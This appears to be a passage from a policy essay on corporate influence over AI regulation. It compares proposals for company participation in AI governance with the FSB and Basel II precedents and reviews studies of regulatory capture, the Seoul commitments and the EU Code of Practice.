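Another possible reply is that today's leaders may not stay ahead long enough for the rules to entrench them. Bremmer and Suleyman write in the essay that the leading companies might keep their advantage or "be eclipsed by a raft of smaller players" as open-source development spreads. In their December 2023 article for the IMF's magazine, they call a gradual influx of small players "just as likely" as continued dominance.

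Bremmer and Suleyman did not offer their prediction about who would control AI as an answer to critics. It would be an awkward answer, because they consider the uncontrolled spread of AI dangerous and designed their proposal to contain it. The better the regime contained it, the less competition the leading firms would face from open models.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said it was good that Meta had released Llama 2, then one of the best open models, and that he saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from it. He worried that models two to four orders of magnitude larger could give small groups or even individuals "state-like powers". He admitted that making this argument after raising so much money to build closed models involved "a bit of a total conflict of interest", and he hoped other people would make it too. He also predicted that open-source models would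 stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years.

The gap has turned out much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so these figures may understate the gap.

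Open models also compete for paying customers. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They described fears that cheap open models would ruin the leading laboratories' profit margins.

Bremmer and Suleyman were right that open models could threaten the leaders, though their phrase "a raft of smaller players" is only partly accurate. Moonshot is a start-up, but Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so running it takes far more hardware than most small companies own.

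Open models kept close to the frontier without the barriers the essay proposes, so their success does not show how they would fare under technoprudentialism, which nobody has put in place. Moonshot did not have to satisfy a global licensing authority, and no Geotechnology Stability Board could order its weights offline. Axios reported that the United States still had no detailed safety standards for its own models in July 2026. The success of open models does make a takedown power more consequential, because it would now apply to some of the leading firms' closest competitors.

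The incumbents disagree about restricting open models. In July 2026, amid reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other firms signed a letter backing open-weight AI. Google and OpenAI joined them within days, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). This counts against Gurley's picture of incumbents united against open source, but signing a letter commits a firm to little, and OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models that same week.

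Anthropic did not sign, and its CEO, Amodei, wrote that he had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that banning Chinese ones would not stop bad actors. He added that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He may well be sincere, but a ban would still entrench American companies.

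## What happened when companies took part in rule-making, in finance and in AI

### Who sits on the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board, on which Bremmer and Suleyman modelled their crisis body, does not admit companies. Its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) allows three kinds of members: public authorities responsible for financial stability, such as finance ministries and central banks; international financial institutions, such as the IMF; and international bodies that set standards or coordinate supervisors. The Board kept this rule when it amended its articles of association (Financial Stability Board, 2025), and the attached list of members includes no commercial banks. The member closest to an exception is the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes rules for company accounts.

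Companies can still take part in the FSB's work. The charter says that the FSB should consult the private sector when it develops standards and have a structured process for public comment. The FSB's chair can invite company representatives to particular sessions of the plenary, and its working groups may include outsiders. Senior managers from private firms sit with officials on a taskforce on cross-border payments, according to EACCNY's *The Financial Stability Board appoints new members to its Taskforce*. But only the plenary makes decisions, and these require a consensus of the members.

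Eurasia Group's statement that macroprudential governance "brings together regulators and private actors" is true of the meetings but not of the decisions. The FSB is a good precedent for consulting AI companies, but not for making them parties to an agreement. Its decisions do not bind even its own members, so national authorities have to turn them into rules for banks, and the banks do not sign an agreement.

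The essay leaves open how the states' veto would work. One answer is the FSB's method, in which the plenary decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

### The large banks and Basel II

Companies can shape a committee's rules without sitting on it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, consisted entirely of central banks and supervisors when it wrote the Basel II accord between 1999 and 2004. Lall (2012) argues in *From failure to failure* that the largest international banks captured the committee anyway.

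The first Basel accord, of 1988, set minimum levels of capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs a bank's losses before the bank defaults. A bank needed $8 million of capital for every $100 million it lent to companies. Banks would rather hold less, because capital costs them more than borrowed money. When the Basel Committee set out to replace the accord, it wanted to keep at least as much capital in the system, put banks on a more equal footing and cover more kinds of risk.

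The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for major American and European banks, wanted large banks to be allowed to measure credit risk with their own models. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted that the models were ready, and the Basel Committee's first paper, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. But the IIF was unusually well connected. A former chairman of the committee had co-founded it, and its managing director was a close friend of the chairman at the time. Before negotiations began, the IIF had set up a group to advise the committee on the draft.

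By mid-2000 every member of the committee had adopted the IIF's view. Small banks learned of this from the second draft in 2001, when an officer of an American community banks' association found the approach "already set in stone". An official study in 2006 estimated that banks using the advanced models would need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks using the standard method would need 1.7% more. With these changes, a large bank would hold about $5.9 million in capital against $100 million of company loans, and a small bank about $8.1 million.

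If Lall is right, both forms of the objection to technoprudentialism apply to Basel II, because the same provision gave the public less protection and gave large banks an advantage over small ones.

Lall's evidence is the order of events, supported by committee documents and interviews. It is fairly persuasive, because the regulators started out sceptical and changed their minds as the lobbying intensified. A former committee member admitted that the industry had talked the committee into asking for too little capital against credit derivatives, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". Still, making capital follow risk more closely was a respectable aim, and some regulators may simply have believed that the banks' models would do it. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, warn that people too readily treat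 outcomes that favour banks as evidence of capture.

*The political economy of financial regulation* offers a broader test, using leaked voting records from the Basel II and III negotiations. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's leading bank opposed it. Regulators who had previously worked at large banks drove the effect, which is harder to explain by national interest than agreement alone would be. A regulator might have good reason to agree with its country's largest bank, since a rule that hurts the bank may hurt the country's economy too.

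Bremmer and Suleyman could reasonably reply that giving companies an official seat in an open process would be better than Basel, where the committee met in private and kept no public record of whom it consulted. Lall's explanation suggests that openness would not be enough. He argues that whoever reaches the drafters first gains the most, because the draft becomes harder to reverse at each later stage. Early access stops mattering only if well-informed legislators have to ratify the result. Legislators usually had to endorse the Basel rules, but these were too technical for them to exercise real control. The essay's state veto would have the same weakness. If officials brought in the leading AI laboratories a year before anyone else, including many other groups later would do little to correct the draft.

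### Whether macroprudential regulation restrains capture

The macroprudential rules that followed the 2008 crash might resist capture better. Baker (2010) raised this possibility in the title of *Restraining regulatory capture?*, an article on global financial governance. The best reason for hope is that regulators changed their beliefs. According to Baker (2017), in *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation*, supervisors before the crash largely asked big banks what they did and checked their methods of managing risk, assuming that markets with enough information would regulate themselves.

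Macroprudential regulators start from the opposite assumption. When prices rise, the risk estimated by every bank's model falls, so every bank lends more and pushes prices up further. An official who accepts this has grounds to refuse a bank's request even if the bank understands its own business better.

Baker also explains why officials may not use those grounds. Restraint is most needed during a boom, when hardly anyone wants it. Baker quotes Claudio Borio, of the Bank for International Settlements, saying there was "no ready-made constituency against the inebriating feeling of growing rich". Central bankers' usual solution is independence from politicians, but Baker thinks unelected officials who restrict people's access to credit will eventually have to defend their legitimacy. In another article, *Explaining the stunted rise of macroprudential regulatory philosophies*, Baker found that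 the new approach had had a "stunted or arrested development".

The officials who brought about this change had developed their ideas inside public institutions, some of them long before the crash. By contrast, Bremmer and Suleyman justify technoprudentialism partly by how little governments understand AI. AI regulators would need comparable knowledge of their own before they could overrule companies as confidently.

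### Two studies of influence on AI policy

The evidence about AI is thinner because most of the rules are new. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the experts an early version of what became a list of 15 ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

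Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, covers steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and promoting the industry's own standards as the default. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and selectively releasing or withholding information in nine. Agenda-setting and control of information are most useful at the start of rule-making, which fits Lall's account of Basel.

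Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The experts gave these views before any of the major rules on general-purpose AI had taken effect.

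In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted corporate tactics into 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. It found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Labelling was also difficult. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

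Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more broadly than is needed to test Bremmer and Suleyman's essay. Many of their instances involve companies breaking or stretching existing laws on copyright, privacy or competition, which may be wrong without changing any rule. Their category for direct involvement in rule-making covers only companies that lack a legal mandate. The seat that Bremmer and Suleyman propose would give companies that mandate, so it would fall outside the category.

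Wei and colleagues can show which kinds of influence informed people notice, and Birhane and colleagues can show which kinds journalists report. Neither team set out to measure how often company participation makes a rule worse, and Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent of capture. Measuring the effect on rules would require comparing rules that companies helped draft with similar rules that they did not. It would also require some agreement on what counts as worse, but the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

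### The Seoul commitments

The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 came close to Bremmer and Suleyman's idea of companies as signatories. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu. Inflection and Microsoft also signed, two months after Suleyman had left Inflection for Microsoft.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies set their own thresholds, and the text included no penalties.

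Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks by the deadline, but xAI had only a draft and several other signatories published nothing in time. Anthropic had had such a policy since September 2023, so the promise mostly confirmed its existing practice. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suspected that large companies favour such rules because they add little to the companies' own costs and force competitors to catch up.

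The strongest promise has also proved easy to revise. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that Anthropic's early policies included commitments to pause or halt, and that its 2026 rewrite replaced them with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and risk reports. Anthropic could make that change alone. The Seoul signatories did produce documents that outsiders can read and criticise, which has some value, but their signatures gave no government the power to enforce what they had written.

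### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union started from a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet these duties and others on transparency and copyright. Independent experts drafted the code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting.

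Birhane and colleagues write that each stage diluted the code until its protections for human rights became optional. The final text partly supports this claim. It requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have considerable say in whether those risks are serious enough to require action.

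It is harder to show that the developers' access caused this. The European Commission was by then promising to simplify its digital laws, and Birhane and colleagues describe governments as willingly helping to weaken the rules. The drafters may also have focused on dangers that existing tests could detect. A fair test would compare the developers' requests in their workshops with the changes in the next draft, as Lall did for the IIF.

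The duties to evaluate, test and report survived because they were in the Act, which the drafters of the code could not amend. Companies could influence how the code interpreted those duties but could not negotiate them away at that stage. Signing the code was voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applied to it. The EU therefore obtained the companies' expertise without needing their consent.

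### Participation under public control

In June 2026 the Google DeepMind chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked the G7 leaders for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part alongside the companies and the resulting standards are enforceable.

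Companies usually set standards for technical matters, such as how AI agents exchange messages. Brookings also wants standards for how companies behave in the market, including whether they give other developers access to computing power, and audits to check compliance. Governments would oversee the whole process. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta donate to it, but it asks more of them than Hassabis did.

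Brookings offers the Basel Committee, whose capital standards national regulators enforce, as one model. (Brookings dates the committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, but it was founded in 1974.) Basel is a good example of enforcement but a poor example of independence, because Lall thinks that large banks shaped both Basel II and Basel III in their favor. Companies that help write a standard gain more from it when it is enforceable, so enforcement makes independence more important. Brookings does not say who would write the first draft or when each group would see it.

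Mehta's design is more specific about capture. AI companies would report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearing house, and riskier systems would need stronger safeguards. To guard against capture, Mehta proposes a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with several kinds of member, and enough technical staff in government to check companies' claims. Company engineers could serve in rotation on the groups that respond to reports, but they would have to step aside from cases involving their own employer.

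Mehta also tries to prevent AI companies from using their own models as the banks did. One proposed measure estimates the damage a system could do as its training compute multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy and one for reach. A company that gave its system 0.4 for autonomy instead of 0.8 would halve the result. Mehta therefore proposes that trained evaluators assign scores from standard tables, that the company's figure be published next to the standard one, and that outside auditors check both.

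The inspiration is a later Basel rule that prevents a bank from using its own models to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. In the earlier example, where the small bank needed $8.1 million of capital, the large bank would need at least $5.9 million under this rule, roughly what it would have needed under Basel II. The comparison is rough because the standard method has since changed, but it suggests that a floor limits a large firm's advantage without removing it.

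Mehta also suggests that developers help set the thresholds, which could let the companies' influence back in. Their participation is meant to discourage them from racing to pass a threshold before stricter rules apply, and to make the rules seem more legitimate to them. The waiting periods and meeting records would make any influence over the thresholds easier to see, but officials would still need their own evidence to set a different threshold. Mehta would give the technical evaluation to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently has no power to require incident reports.
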